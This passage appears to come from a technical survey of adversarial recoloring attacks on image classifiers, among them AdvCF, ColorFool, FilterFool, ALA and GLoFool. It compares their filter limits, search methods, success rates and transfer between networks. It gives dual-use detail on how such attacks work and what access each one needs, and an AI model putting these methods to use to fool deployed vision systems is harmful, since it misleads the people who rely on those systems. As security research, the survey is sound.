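Step 5 always goes back to the original photo, so the edits do not accumulate and the result is a single curve in each channel. The main experiments use 100 rounds, with $\alpha=1$, $K=64$ and $\epsilon=16$. Cross-entropy worked about as well as the Carlini-Wagner loss, unlike in Carlini and Wagner's results with small noise.

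These steps are large relative to the range each parameter is allowed. A step of length 1 spread evenly over 192 parameters changes each by about 0.07, and the range, from 1/64 to 16/64, is only 0.23 wide. Three or four such steps can move a parameter from one end to the other, so many a parameter probably ends up at one of its limits.

All the parameters start at the lower limit, so they can only increase at first. The curve can still become flatter in places, because each piece's slope depends on its parameter's share of the sum, and raising the other parameters reduces that share.

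### What the limits permit

Zhao (2020), in *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter*, writes the same limit as a ratio between each parameter and its starting value. The limit means that the steepest piece of the finished curve may be at most $\epsilon$ times as steep as the flattest. Every curve that meets this condition is in the filter space, because multiplying all its parameters by the same number can bring them within the limits without changing the curve.

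With $K=64$ and $\epsilon=16$, the formula gives slopes from about 0.06 to about 13. A piece is steepest when its parameter is 16/64 and the other 63 are 1/64. The parameters then sum to 79/64, and the slope is 64 × 16/79. A piece is flattest when its parameter is 1/64 and the other 63 are 16/64, which gives a slope of 64/1,009. The two extremes cannot occur in the same curve, because they differ by a factor of about 200 and slopes within one curve can differ by at most a factor of 16.

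The limit also determines how far a channel value can move. The largest increase comes from making the curve as steep as possible up to some point and as flat as possible after it. With $\epsilon=16$, the best place for the bend is at an input of 0.2, which becomes 0.8. In general the largest change is $(\sqrt{\epsilon}-1)/(\sqrt{\epsilon}+1)$, provided there are enough pieces to place the bend accurately. For 64 pieces, the limits work out as follows:

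| $\epsilon$ | Flattest possible piece | Steepest possible piece | Largest change to a channel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 7.2 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 13.0 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 32.3 | 0.78 |

A change of 0.60 is 153 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary photo, about 19 times the usual small-noise limit of 8. The attack doesn't always change the image that much. In an early draft of the AdvCF paper, Zhao and colleagues report an $L_\infty$ distance of about 90 steps at $\epsilon=16$, compared with 46 for ACE in the conference paper. The $L_2$ distance of 80.6 was also about twice ACE's.

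AdvCF made larger changes than ACE but fooled Inception-V3, a standard ImageNet classifier, on fewer photos (88.7%, compared with 93.2%). The lower rate may be because AdvCF had only 100 steps of fixed length, while ACE had up to 500 Adam steps. AdvCF does not favor milder curves within its limits, but its stronger edits transfer better to other classifiers.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the limit needn't be tight because the filter keeps colors uniform even when the changes are large. This is true of pixels with the same color, but less true of pixels with nearly the same color. An ordinary photo has 256 levels per channel, and each of the curve's 64 pieces covers about four of them. A piece with a slope of 13 moves neighboring levels 13 levels apart, which could break a smooth sky into visible bands.

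Hu and colleagues warn that such banding, known as posterization, can appear when their system edits 8-bit photos. They found banding or saturation artifacts in under 5% of the photos in one dataset, but their edits were probably much gentler, since they designed the filter for professional retouching, where curves usually stay close to the straight line. They found that eight pieces were enough for typical curves. AdvCF's usual filter space includes these curves and many others that photographers wouldn't use.

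### More pieces and wider limits

Zhao and colleagues tested ACE with different numbers of pieces, $K$, at four values of the penalty weight $\lambda$. More pieces raised the success rate slightly but took longer. Some of that gain may come from the weaker penalty at larger $K$ rather than from the extra flexibility. Lowering $\lambda$ also raised the success rate, but removing the penalty gave unrealistic colors. A value of 10 limited the attack's success, and they chose 5 as a compromise.

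In AdvCF, $\epsilon$ has the same meaning for any number of curve pieces $K$. Splitting a four-piece curve into 64 pieces doesn't change its slopes, so a curve that met the $\epsilon$ limit still meets it. The 64-piece filter space therefore contains the whole four-piece space, and the effect of $K$ can be studied separately from that of $\epsilon$.

In the early draft, Zhao and colleagues found that raising either $K$ or $\epsilon$ increased the success rate on Inception-V3, which leveled off within 100 rounds. AdvCF succeeded on 80.0% of photos with $K=32$ and $\epsilon=8$, and doubling both settings raised the rate to the 88.7% above. In the final paper, they report that cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 reduced the success rate by 15% and saved a quarter of the running time, which was 12 seconds per photo without batches.

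Zhao used AdvCF to lower the scores that a photo-quality model gave to 550 good photos, with only 20 rounds per photo. With 64 pieces, raising $\epsilon$ from 16 to 32 cut the model's accuracy from 48.0% to 33.3%. With $\epsilon$ kept at 16, going from 64 to 256 pieces made the attack slightly weaker, as accuracy rose from 48.0% to 50.0%. The strongest attack used 256 pieces and $\epsilon=64$, and cut accuracy to 21.8%. Zhao credits larger values of both settings with strengthening the attack, but these runs support only the effect of $\epsilon$.

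With 256 pieces, each piece covers about one brightness level of an 8-bit photo, so a finer curve would add almost nothing. Twenty rounds may also be too few to adjust 768 parameters. The failures in this experiment had garish colors.

Evenly spaced pieces are wasteful for many photos. In a night scene, for example, most pixels fall in the few darkest pieces, so the attacker has little fine control over them, while the bright pieces directly affect hardly any pixels. Zhao and colleagues suggested giving the attack more freedom in the color ranges that a photo uses, but did not test this.

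Some of the benefit of using many pieces may have little to do with color. Suppose the pieces of a 64-piece curve alternate between slopes of about 1.88 and 0.12, a ratio of 16. The curve would stay within four brightness steps of the straight line. The photo's overall colors would look the same, but smooth areas would gain a faint pattern that is closer to small noise than to a photo filter. Smoothing the optimized curves and testing the photos again would show how much the attack depends on such detail.

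### Gradients against random search

Zhao and colleagues also searched for successful curves without gradients. For ACE, they drew each parameter at random between 0 and 1, and for AdvCF, from the range that $\epsilon$ allows. Random search succeeded less often than the gradient attack in both cases, even with ten times as many tries in the AdvCF comparison. Dividing the curve into more pieces helped the gradient attack but hurt the random search.

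Gradient-based optimization works well with extra parameters because one backward pass through the classifier gives a derivative for every parameter, whether there are 12 or 192. If brighter shadows would help fool the classifier, a gradient step raises many neighboring parameters together. It can also adjust two nearby ranges differently if that works better.

Zhao and colleagues say the search space grows exponentially, which makes successful curves too hard for the random search to find. Another, more specific reason is that steep and flat pieces tend to cancel out when a program draws many slopes independently. At $\epsilon=16$, a random four-piece curve typically moves the middle of the range up or down by about 0.13. A random 64-piece curve moves it by only about 0.03, or eight brightness steps, although the limits allow 0.44. Most random 64-piece curves are therefore jagged but barely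 change the photo overall.

The decline comes from how the search samples the filter space, because the larger space still contains every successful curve from the smaller one. An attacker without gradients could avoid much of the problem by drawing random four-piece or smooth curves. The comparison therefore shows a clear advantage over drawing every parameter independently, but it probably understates what a black-box attacker could do with a sensible random search.

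### Following an Instagram style

A curve that fools a classifier needn't make the photo attractive. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed steering ACE toward a popular Instagram filter, by replacing the penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the distance from a filtered copy of the photo:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\mathrm{CW}}\big(F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\,\big\|F_\theta(x)-x_{\text{style}}\big\|_2^2$$

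Here $x_{\text{style}}$ is the photo after the Instagram filter. The search still starts from the original photo, so the result is always a curve edit of that photo, even where the Instagram filter made changes a curve can't reproduce.

The ACE paper shows examples in two styles, Hefe and Gotham. For AdvCF, Zhao and colleagues used Nashville and Toaster, with $\lambda=0.0001$. This small weight makes sense because the penalty sums the squared differences over all pixel values. If 268,203 values each differ from the target by 0.1, the sum is about 2,680, and the weight reduces it to about 0.27.

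Attacks guided by the Instagram filters Nashville and Toaster cut a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 8.7% and 8.5%, respectively. The filters alone left accuracy above 86%, so most of the failures come from optimizing the curve rather than from the style. The guided version also replaces AdvCF's hard limits with a penalty, so it no longer has the explicit filter space that motivated the redesign.

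The guidance can fail when the model is hard to fool. Zhao found that, against the photo-quality model, the search concentrated on lowering the score and did not reach the intended style. JPEG compression also weakened this version of the attack, raising the model's accuracy from 35.1% to 44.9%. In the four runs with hard limits, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points.

### Separate curves for image regions

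A single set of curves treats a cat and the blanket under it alike wherever their channel values match. But a blanket could be almost any color, while a green cat looks wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried giving each region its own curves:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_n \Big[ J\big(F_{\theta_n}(x\cdot M_n)\big) + \lambda \sum_i w_n\Big(\theta_{n,i}-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2 \Big], \qquad \sum_n w_n = 1$$

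A segmentation network, which divides a photo into objects and background, supplies the masks $M_n$. Each mask keeps one region and turns the rest black. $J$ is the attack's loss, and the weight $w_n$ sets how strongly the penalty holds a region to its original colors. In the paper's example, a high weight on the cat and a low one on the blanket gave a more realistic picture than the reverse weighting. The paper illustrates the method with pictures and reports no success rates.

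The formula as printed scores each region separately against a black background. An attacker needs the whole photo to fool the classifier, so it would make more sense to add the filtered regions together before scoring them, as in $J\big(\sum_n F_{\theta_n}(x\cdot M_n)\big)$. Adding them works because the curve maps 0 to 0, so the black areas stay black.

Adjusting regions separately makes the edit less uniform than the original filter, since two pixels of the same color on either side of a mask's edge can get different colors. If the segmentation network misses part of the cat's ear, that part is recolored along with the blanket.

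### Whether an explicit filter space helps

Zhao and colleagues argue that AdvCF allows systematic tests that cAdv and ReColorAdv do not, because it directly limits the numbers that define the edit. The argument is convincing for cAdv, which has no explicit bound, so nobody can say that one setting allows every edit another does and more. With AdvCF, a researcher can train a classifier at $\epsilon=8$, test it at 4 and 16, and know that each filter space contains the smaller ones. If an attack finds fewer failures in a larger space, its search must have missed some.

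The case against ReColorAdv is weaker. It changes each color between grid points by an average of the changes at neighboring grid points, so no pixel's color can change by more than the cap on grid colors. The allowed edits form an explicit set, which a researcher can enlarge step by step. The smoothness penalty is vague because it affects which edits the attack finds but excludes none. ACE's penalty has the same weakness. Replacing ReColorAdv's penalty with a hard limit would answer most of the objection. Hosseini and Poovendran's random color shifts from 2018 also had an explicit and much simpler set of allowed edits.

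AdvCF is arguably easier to interpret, though a curve with a few pieces is more practical to copy into photo software than one with 64. To illustrate the point, Zhao and colleagues use eight pieces and $\epsilon=4$, which keeps slopes between about 0.28 and 2.9, rather than the stronger settings of their main experiments.

Curves also work at any image size, unlike cAdv's network. An attacker can find a curve on a small copy and apply it to the full photo, much as *Exposure* chooses its edits on a 64-by-64-pixel copy. The attacker should still test the full-size result, because shrinking an edited photo doesn't give exactly the same pixels as editing a shrunken one, especially when the curve is steep.

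An attack may miss the worst edit even when the set of allowed edits is known. With only two pieces per channel, each curve has one free number, so 50 settings per channel give 125,000 combinations. A researcher could test all of them on a few dozen photos and count how often the gradient search misses an edit that fools the classifier. Zhao and colleagues did not run this check.

The value of $\epsilon$ also does not measure how much a photo appears to change. Two photos attacked at the same $\epsilon$ have the same set of curves available, but one may look natural and the other heavily edited. For example, a curve that is steep only in the shadows can transform a night scene but hardly affect a snowfield.

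## Attacks guided by image regions, color libraries and imitated filters

Color curves change a photo's colors regardless of what it shows. Other recoloring attacks use a guide, such as a network that finds objects, a collection of colors from real photos, or a filter that people already use. The guide is meant to keep the picture plausible, so the result depends on how well the guide suits the photo.

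### Rules for people, sky, plants and water

ColorFool is based on the assumption that viewers notice odd colors more on some things than on others. A segmentation network first assigns every pixel to one of 150 region types. Shamsabadi and colleagues single out people, sky, vegetation and water as regions whose colors viewers have firm expectations about. The attack leaves the colors of people unchanged, limits the color changes in the other three, and recolors the rest of the photo freely.

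Each change is a shift in CIELAB's a and b channels. On try $n$ out of at most $N$, a pixel in region $k$ changes from $x_k$ to

$$x'_k = x_k + \frac{n}{N}\,\big(0,\; s^a_k,\; s^b_k\big)$$

The zero leaves the lightness unchanged. The attack draws the shifts $s^a_k$ and $s^b_k$ at random and stops as soon as the label changes, so it needs only the classifier's label for each try. The factor $n/N$ keeps the shifts small in early tries. For walls, furniture and everything else outside the four categories, the shifts can come from the whole range of a and b. As written, the formula gives all of these regions the same shift.

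At full strength, a permitted shift puts all vegetation on the green side of a and the yellow side of b, and all sky and water on the green and blue sides. This suits a blue sky but turns an orange sunset toward blue. If the sunset's a values run from 10 to 40 and its b values from 20 to 60, every full-strength shift lowers a by at least 40 and b by at least 60.

The ranges also depend on the most extreme pixels in a region. A lawn whose *a* values run from −40 to −10 may shift by between −88 and +10. If the segmentation network includes a single red petal with an *a* value of 60, the range shrinks to between −88 and −60, and the whole lawn must turn a much stronger green.

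Four categories also leave out many things with familiar colors. The attack can give a banana or a dog any color, but a T-shirt keeps its own because it counts as part of the person wearing it. *Natural Color Fool* criticizes the categories as chosen by intuition. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes another failure, in which the segmentation network splits a sea into two regions and the attack gives each a different color.

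On 3,000 ImageNet photos, ColorFool changed the label given by ResNet50, a widely used classifier, in 91.7% of cases, and the label given by AlexNet, an older and less accurate one, in 99.5%. Of the images made against ResNet50, 59.2% also fooled AlexNet, but only 11.4% transferred in the other direction. Dropping the rules for the four categories raised success on ResNet50 only slightly, to 94.8%. Shamsabadi and colleagues call the colors of that version unrealistic, though both versions received the same automatic quality score.

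The attack was also run 500 times on each of 13 photos. Although the colors varied from run to run, most runs on a given photo ended in the same wrong label. This suggests that random recoloring mainly lowers the correct label's score until a label with a similar score ranks above it, rather than adding colors that the classifier associates with something else.

### Palettes taken from real photos

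Natural Color Fool replaces ColorFool's rules with a library of colors for 150 object types. The library comes from ADE20K, a collection of photos in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each type, the method sorts the examples into 20 groups with similar coloring. It stores the colors of one real object from each group because an average over the group might not look natural.

The attack then works as follows:

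1. Segment the photo and measure how much of its area each object type covers.
2. Pick one of the 20 stored palettes at random for each type, and mix the palettes in proportion to area.
3. Recolor the photo so that the average and spread of its colors match the mixture.
4. Do this for 50 random mixtures, and keep the one that brings a substitute classifier closest to a mistake or furthest into one.
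5. Adjust the recoloring with 15 gradient steps on the substitute classifier.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are ten results, and keep the strongest.

The recoloring in step 3 is

$$x' = T\,(x-\mu_x) + \mu_H$$

where $x$ is a pixel's CIELAB color, $\mu_x$ is the photo's average color, $\mu_H$ is the mixture's average, and $T$ is a matrix of nine numbers. With a single channel, $T$ would be the ratio of the two spreads. Suppose the b values in the photo average 10 with a spread of 5, and those in the mixture average 30 with a spread of 10. Then $T$ is 2, and a pixel with a b value of 15 changes to 2 × 5 + 30 = 40. With three channels, the matrix also accounts for colors that vary together. The gradient steps may change each of its entries by at most 0.2.

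The method applies the same matrix to every pixel. Each palette belongs to an object type, but the formula doesn't require the car to use the car palette or the lawn to use the lawn palette. The method uses the matrix that moves the colors least overall, so the two are unlikely to swap palettes completely, but it guarantees a realistic mixture of colors only for the photo as a whole.

This also makes the attack less sensitive to segmentation errors than ColorFool. A mislabeled region alters the mixture in proportion to its area and leaves no edge in the picture. *Natural Color Fool* tested three segmentation networks, and the share of images made on ResNet-18 that fooled VGG-19, another standard classifier, stayed between 68.0% and 72.1%.

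The higher figure is the attack's main result. In the same test, cAdv reached 40.8% and ColorFool 27.8%. VGG-19 already misclassified 11.4% of the unaltered photos, and these errors appear to count toward all the rates.

A further experiment separates the effect of the palettes from that of the search. With random palettes, error rates rose from 19.2% to 27.3% on Inception-v3 and from 11.4% to 30.9% on VGG-19. The full attack, guided by Inception-v3, raised them to 83.8% and 57.7%. Optimization accounts for most of the added errors on Inception-v3. On VGG-19, random palettes alone produce about two fifths of the added errors, so this classifier has trouble with unusual palettes even when they aren't optimized.

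The library can also match the photo poorly. ADE20K's 150 types include only one for animals in general, so the palette for a white egret may come from a brown cow. The paper acknowledges that twenty palettes per type leave gaps. Agarla and Cavallaro add in *GLoFool* that Natural Color Fool, ACE and AdvCF can push a photo toward a single color.

### A network that imitates a filter

FilterFool starts from a filter with a known formula. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) uses a log transformation, which brightens dark areas and compresses bright ones; gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the midtones; and two filters that sharpen detail. Only the log and gamma filters resemble recoloring, while the detail filters change local contrast.

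The attack trains a small neural network to produce the changes for a photo. One part of the loss compares these changes with those the real filter would make, both pixel by pixel and in structure. The other part pushes the classifier toward a mistake. Training ends when the classifier is wrong and the changes are close enough to the filter's, or after 3,000 steps.

The mistake must also be a substantial one. ImageNet has labels for about 130 dog breeds, and calling a husky a malamute already counts as a success for an ordinary untargeted attack. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore sort the thousand labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and use the loss

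$$L_{\text{sem}} = \sum_{i \in G}\max(z_i,0)\;-\;\max_{i\notin G} z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of label $i$ and $G$ is the group that contains the original label. If a photo gets 6 for husky, 5 for malamute and 4 for tabby cat, the loss is 6 + 5 − 4 = 7. Swapping the two dog scores leaves it at 7, so the attack has to lower both or raise a label from another group.

This distinction affects the success rates of other attacks. ColorFool's success rate on ResNet50 falls from 91.7% to 40.0% when only a label from a different group counts as a success. It made the classifier label 317 of 390 dog photos as another breed, a mistake that would matter little in many applications.

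FilterFool fooled ResNet50 on nearly every photo, even by the stricter standard. The real filters changed far fewer labels. The log transformation changed 6% of them, the non-linear detail filter 29%, and a strong gamma correction 39%.

The gap between 6% and 100% for the log transformation must come from where the network's output differs from the filter's. These differences seem to behave like small noise. Reducing the photo to eight levels per color channel cut the log version's success from 100% to 41.3%. Only 16.8% of its images also fooled ResNet18, compared with 12.7% for a standard small-noise attack and 40.7% for the non-linear detail version of FilterFool. The log version is therefore better described as a hidden perturbation on a filtered photo than as evidence that log filters endanger classifiers.

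Shamsabadi and colleagues also asked 33 people to compare FilterFool's images with the output of the real filters. Each pair appeared for seven seconds beside the original photo, and the viewers said whether the two filtered versions looked different. They saw no difference in 83.4% of the answers. This shows that FilterFool imitates the filters closely, but it doesn't show that its images look natural. A real filter can make a photo look harsh if it doesn't suit the scene, and a faithful copy will look just as harsh.

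### Changing only the lightness

The Adversarial Lightness Attack (ALA) applies a 64-piece curve to CIELAB's L (lightness) channel, much as ACE does to red, green and blue. It leaves the a and b channels unchanged, which avoids strange hues. Huang and colleagues reason that people are used to seeing the same scene under different light, so a change in lightness shouldn't raise suspicion.

An ordinary curve, which never falls, fooled ResNet50 on 84.3% of photos. Huang and colleagues then allowed some pieces to slope downward and started the search from random slopes between −0.2 and 0.8 instead of from the unchanged photo. If the starting slopes are spread evenly, about 13 of the 64 pieces start out sloping downward. Together, the two changes raised the success rate to 99.0% but made the pictures look unnatural.

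Two restrictions reduce the damage. The new lightness values must stay between the darkest and brightest values in the original, which prevents new glare and black patches. A second term in the loss discourages nearly flat pieces, because these merge different shades into one. The paper's formula for the combined objective gives this term the wrong sign, which would reward flat pieces, but the description of the algorithm makes clear that the term is meant to penalize them.

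With both restrictions, the success rate on ResNet50 was 97.5%. The restrictions reduced transfer much more, with the share of these images that also fooled VGG-19 falling from 64.0% to 44.1%. The share for ACE was 61.7%.

ALA's curve differs from new lighting because it ignores position and changes all pixels of equal lightness alike. A real lamp can make a dark table brighter than a white wall if the lamp is closer to the table. Where the curve slopes downward, the shading on a smoothly shaded ball reverses within a band, which no lamp would cause. The comparison with lighting is most believable when the curve rises throughout, but the attack is then weaker.

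Huang and colleagues also tried the attack with real lamps. They photographed an object, computed an ALA version of the photo with a simpler 16-piece curve and no random start, then rearranged the lamps to make the scene resemble that version and took a new photo. The new photos fooled the classifier for 80% of 50 objects. They give no rate for lamps rearranged at random, so it isn't clear how much the ALA version helped.

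In another test, they fine-tuned ResNet50 on 6,000 ALA images and 6,000 originals. Its accuracy on photos with artificial lightness changes rose from 58.9% to 62.0%. They did not test whether training on ordinary brightness changes would have helped as much.

### Chains of ready-made filters

The most direct way to make an edit look familiar is to use filters people already have on their phones. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021) uses programmed imitations of five Instagram filters: Clarendon, Juno, Reyes, Gingham and Lark. Gingham, for example, lowers the highlights and saturation for a faded look. Each filter has an intensity setting and a strength setting. The strength setting controls how much of the filtered photo is blended with the original, so a strength of 0.3 gives 30% filtered photo and 70% original.

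The attack looks for one chain of filters that fools the classifier on as many photos as possible. An outer search starts with random chains, combines parts of them, and occasionally swaps one filter for another. For each chain, an inner search tunes the filters' settings. The best chains go on to the next round. The method needs no gradients, so it works with any filter and without the classifier's weights.

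The attack selects chains for how well they fool the classifier and avoid a detector called Feature Squeezing. The detector simplifies a photo by smoothing it or reducing its color levels, and flags the photo if the classifier's output changes too much. On test photos, it caught fewer than 5% of the attack images. This is little evidence of whether people would notice the changes, because the detector looks for perturbations that simplification removes, and simplification doesn't remove a color cast.

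Neither goal rewards a natural appearance, so that depends entirely on the filters and their settings. Baia and colleagues warn that filters applied too strongly give unrealistic, oversaturated colors. A chain can have this effect even if each filter looks fine alone. Their attack is still closer to ordinary editing than AdvCF, which fits 192 numbers to each photo. A chain of three filters has six settings, and the same six are used for every photo, like a preset in a photo app.

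GLoFool, from 2024, combines random filters with ColorFool's region shifts. On each try, it applies six edits (contrast, saturation, a tone curve, sharpening, vibrance and sepia) in random order and at random strengths. It then divides the photo into regions, about 52 on average, and shifts each region's a and b values in a random direction. The maximum shift grows over as many as 1,500 tries. One version favors image quality, while the other allows stronger changes and, to improve transfer, keeps the third image that fools the classifier rather than the first.

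Agarla and Cavallaro also tested random filter chains without the region shifts. These fooled ResNet-18 on 89.5% of photos, and successful attacks took 56 tries on average. They fooled ConvNeXt-L, a newer and more accurate classifier, on only 37.2%. Adding the region shifts and the third-image rule raised the rates to 99.6% for ResNet-18 and 90.6% for ConvNeXt-L.

GLoFool's segmentation network outlines regions without identifying what they contain, so the attack has no rule to protect skin or sky. It relies on the color shifts in each region staying small, which is less likely against a strong classifier because the shifts grow until the attack succeeds. ColorFool's changes also grow against stronger classifiers. Its average color change, measured as distance in CIELAB, was 27.3 against ResNet-18 and 43.9 against ConvNeXt-L. The average for the quality version of GLoFool rose only from 22.4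 to 24.7, but this version fooled ConvNeXt-L on just 64.2% of photos.

### Copying a retoucher's steps

*RetouchUAA* (Xie, He and Fang, 2023) imitates the way a photographer edits a picture. Professionals usually edit raw images, whose values are proportional to the light that reached the sensor, so the attack first undoes the brightness curve that image files use for display. It restores the curve at the end.

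Photographers also treat parts of a picture differently, so the attack finds the photo's five main colors and makes a soft mask for each. The closer a pixel is to the main color, the higher its mask value. With $\Omega_k$ as the mask and $R_k$ as the edit, the photo changes to

$$x_{k+1} = R_k(x_k)\,\Omega_k + x_k\,(1-\Omega_k)$$

A pixel with a mask value of 0.8 therefore becomes a blend of 80% edited color and 20% original color. As with cAdv's clusters, a red car and a pair of red lips can be edited the same way.

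For each mask, the attack makes 30 choices from a set of edits that includes changes to hue and white balance. Choosing between separate edits isn't differentiable, so the attack keeps a table of probabilities and samples from it with Gumbel-Softmax, which lets gradients adjust both the probabilities and the settings of each edit.

Because the edits alone can produce ugly pictures, Xie and colleagues use 25,000 professionally retouched images as a guide. They spoiled these images with random edits and used a network to estimate how far each spoiled version was from the professional one. During the attack, the search penalizes images with large estimates. Once an image fools the classifier, the search continues for 30 more steps and returns the image with the lowest estimate from those steps.

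RetouchUAA fooled Inception-v3 on 98.6% of photos, and AdvCF on 87.9%. For the transfer tests, Xie and colleagues adjusted the attacks so that their images had similar automatic quality scores. Of the images made against Inception-v3, 43.7% of RetouchUAA's and 34.9% of AdvCF's also fooled MobileNetV3. The style guide, which keeps RetouchUAA's images close to professional styles, lowered its transfer rate only slightly, from 47.7% to 43.7%.

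Either many professional-looking edits fool classifiers, or the style network that guides RetouchUAA accepts edits that don't look professional. The attack follows that network's gradients, so it could find edits that the network accepts but a photographer would reject. Zhao's attack on a photo-quality model showed that color curves can mislead a network that rates pictures.

The attack also imitates human editing only loosely. It makes 30 choices for each of five masks, or 150 edits in total, far more than most people would make. Xie and colleagues also add a term that pushes the attack to use all its tools equally often. This gives it more ways to fool the classifier, but a photographer picks tools to suit the picture.

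### The guides side by side

| Attack | What keeps the picture plausible | Search method | Access needed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | Segmentation and color rules for four kinds of region | Random shifts that grow with each try | Labels from the classifier | Shifts in a and b, by region |
| Natural Color Fool | Colors of real objects | Random palettes, then gradients | Weights of a substitute classifier | One change of color and lightness for the whole photo |
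| FilterFool | The output of a chosen filter | Gradients that train a small network | Classifier's weights | Pixel changes close to the filter's |
| ALA | Unchanged hues and the photo's own lightness range | Gradients | Classifier's weights | One lightness curve |
| Instagram-filter search | Ready-made filters | Evolution of filter order and settings | Outputs of the classifier and detector | The same filter chain for every photo |
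| GLoFool | Ready-made filters and limited color shifts | Random tries | Labels from the classifier | Filters on the whole photo, then color shifts by region |
| RetouchUAA | Professionally retouched photos | Gradients, with sampled choices of edit | Classifier's weights | Many edits, weighted by color similarity |

The access column doesn't show that sources disagree about Natural Color Fool. Its own paper presents it as a black-box attack because the attacker never needs the target classifier's weights. Agarla and Cavallaro list it as white-box because it computes gradients on some classifier. Both descriptions are accurate, but an attacker using Natural Color Fool faces different obstacles from one using the transfer version of GLoFool. The GLoFool version needed an average of 457 tries for each success against ConvNeXt-L, and an online service could notice or block that many. Someone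 using Natural Color Fool can do all the searching on their own computer and submit a single picture, with no assurance that it will work.

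## Tests on image models: success, transfer and preprocessing

Recoloring attacks nearly always work on a classifier whose weights the attacker has, but they work much less reliably on other classifiers. Reported success rates depend heavily on how strong the researchers let each attack be.

### Attacks with full access

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on photos from ten very different ImageNet categories, such as tarantula, umbrella and golf cart. They used only photos that the classifier had labeled correctly, and each attack aimed for a chosen wrong label. With hints from four clusters, cAdv succeeded in 99.78% of attempts on ResNet50, 99.83% on DenseNet121 and 100% on VGG19. They also tried Hosseini and Poovendran's random color shifts as a targeted attack. These shifts, each set by two random numbers, often cause some mistake, but they reached the chosen label only 1.2% of the time.

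Zhao and colleagues consider it hard for color attacks in general to cause targeted mistakes, and they tested ACE and AdvCF only as untargeted attacks. They ran both on 1,000 photos from a 2017 competition on attacks and defenses. Both attacks had their lowest white-box success rates on Inception-V3, 93.2% for ACE and 88.7% for AdvCF. On AlexNet, ResNet50, VGG19 and DenseNet121, ACE succeeded on 98.3% to 99.9% of photos and AdvCF on 94.9% to 99.5%. So many of these rates are close to 100% that they do little to distinguish the attacks.

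### Transfer to other classifiers

Bhattad and colleagues tested images that cAdv had made to attack ResNet50 on other networks. The images succeeded 28.6% of the time on DenseNet121 and 31.0% on VGG19, compared with about 17% and 11% to 13% for two small-noise attacks. On ResNet152, the rates were 14.1% for cAdv and 1.1% for both noise attacks. These rates are oddly the lowest, since ResNet152 is a deeper version of ResNet50 and should share more of its weaknesses than the other two networks do. The experiments may have counted different outcomes as successes. The paper describes the transfer as targeted but also refers to misclassification rates, which could include any wrong label.

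ACE's images transferred from Inception-V3 to ResNet50 in 16.4% of cases, to VGG19 in 14.9%, to DenseNet121 in 12.4% and to AlexNet in 41.1%. In the same test, cAdv reached 11.3% on ResNet50 and a standard small-noise attack reached 5.0%. But Zhao and colleagues had limited the noise to 2/255, a quarter of the common cap, and had set cAdv to preserve as much of the original color as possible (*k* = 8). Such choices can greatly affect the results. ReColorAdv's rate on ResNet50 rose from 4.5% to 15.6% when the researchers roughly tripled its original limit and raised the learning rate.

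### Tuning the attacks to equal transfer

To compare AdvCF with other attacks more fairly, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the other attacks until their images transferred about as well as AdvCF's. They did this because no single limit means the same thing for a color curve, a colorization network and pixel noise. They then compared white-box success, running time, resistance to preprocessing and how acceptable the images looked.

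| Attack | Inception-V3 (white-box) | AlexNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise, up to 16/255 | 100.0% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 10 |
| cAdv | 93.0% | 58.6% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.2% | 15 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.0% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 15 |
| AdvCF | 88.7% | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 30.3% | 12 |
| ColorFool | 60.2% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 40 |

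Recoloring and noise fool the last three classifiers at similar rates, but recoloring fools AlexNet about twice as often as noise does. The noise needed a limit eight times as high as in the ACE experiment to reach these rates. Recoloring therefore transfers better than noise that is faint enough to go unnoticed, but not better than noise in general.

ColorFool has the lowest white-box success rate and is the slowest, but it is the only color attack here that doesn't use the classifier's weights. It had 500 random tries per photo, while the others had 100 gradient steps. AdvCF takes only about one second per photo when it processes photos in batches of 25. All of these attacks are fast enough for someone who wants to alter a few photos.

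The ranking of the attacks depends on the test setup. *Natural Color Fool* ran them at their default settings, also starting from Inception-v3, and found a higher success rate on ResNet-50 for cAdv (20.8%) than for ACE (15.5%). These rates include photos that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack (7.5% for ResNet-50), whereas the ACE experiment counted only photos on which both classifiers agreed beforehand.

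Success rates from different studies may not be comparable even when the classifier has the same name. ColorFool's success rate on Inception-V3 is 60.2% in the table above, but 84.1% in *Natural Color Fool* and 82.3% in a test by Agarla and Cavallaro, all on the same collection of 1,000 photos. Extra tries explain little of the gap, since Zhao and colleagues got only 65.4% with 1,500 tries. More likely, the groups used different trained copies of the network or prepared the photos differently. Zhao's classifier apparently labeled 95.1% of the unaltered photos correctly, compared with about 81% in the other two studies. A classifier that is already close to a mistake on many photos is easier to fool.

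### Why recolored images transfer

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRAIL* that an attack optimized against one classifier transfers only if the second classifier relies on the same exploitable features. If this alone determined whether color-curve attacks transfer, the choice of the first classifier should matter a great deal.

The choice of source network seems to matter less than the choice of target network. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, AdvCF images made using the other four networks fooled Inception-V3 in 15.5% to 17.2% of cases. For AlexNet, the range was 62.1% to 71.0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily from a complex network to a simple one than the reverse. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that strong color changes confuse weak classifiers and the network used to choose the change adds only modestly to the success rate.

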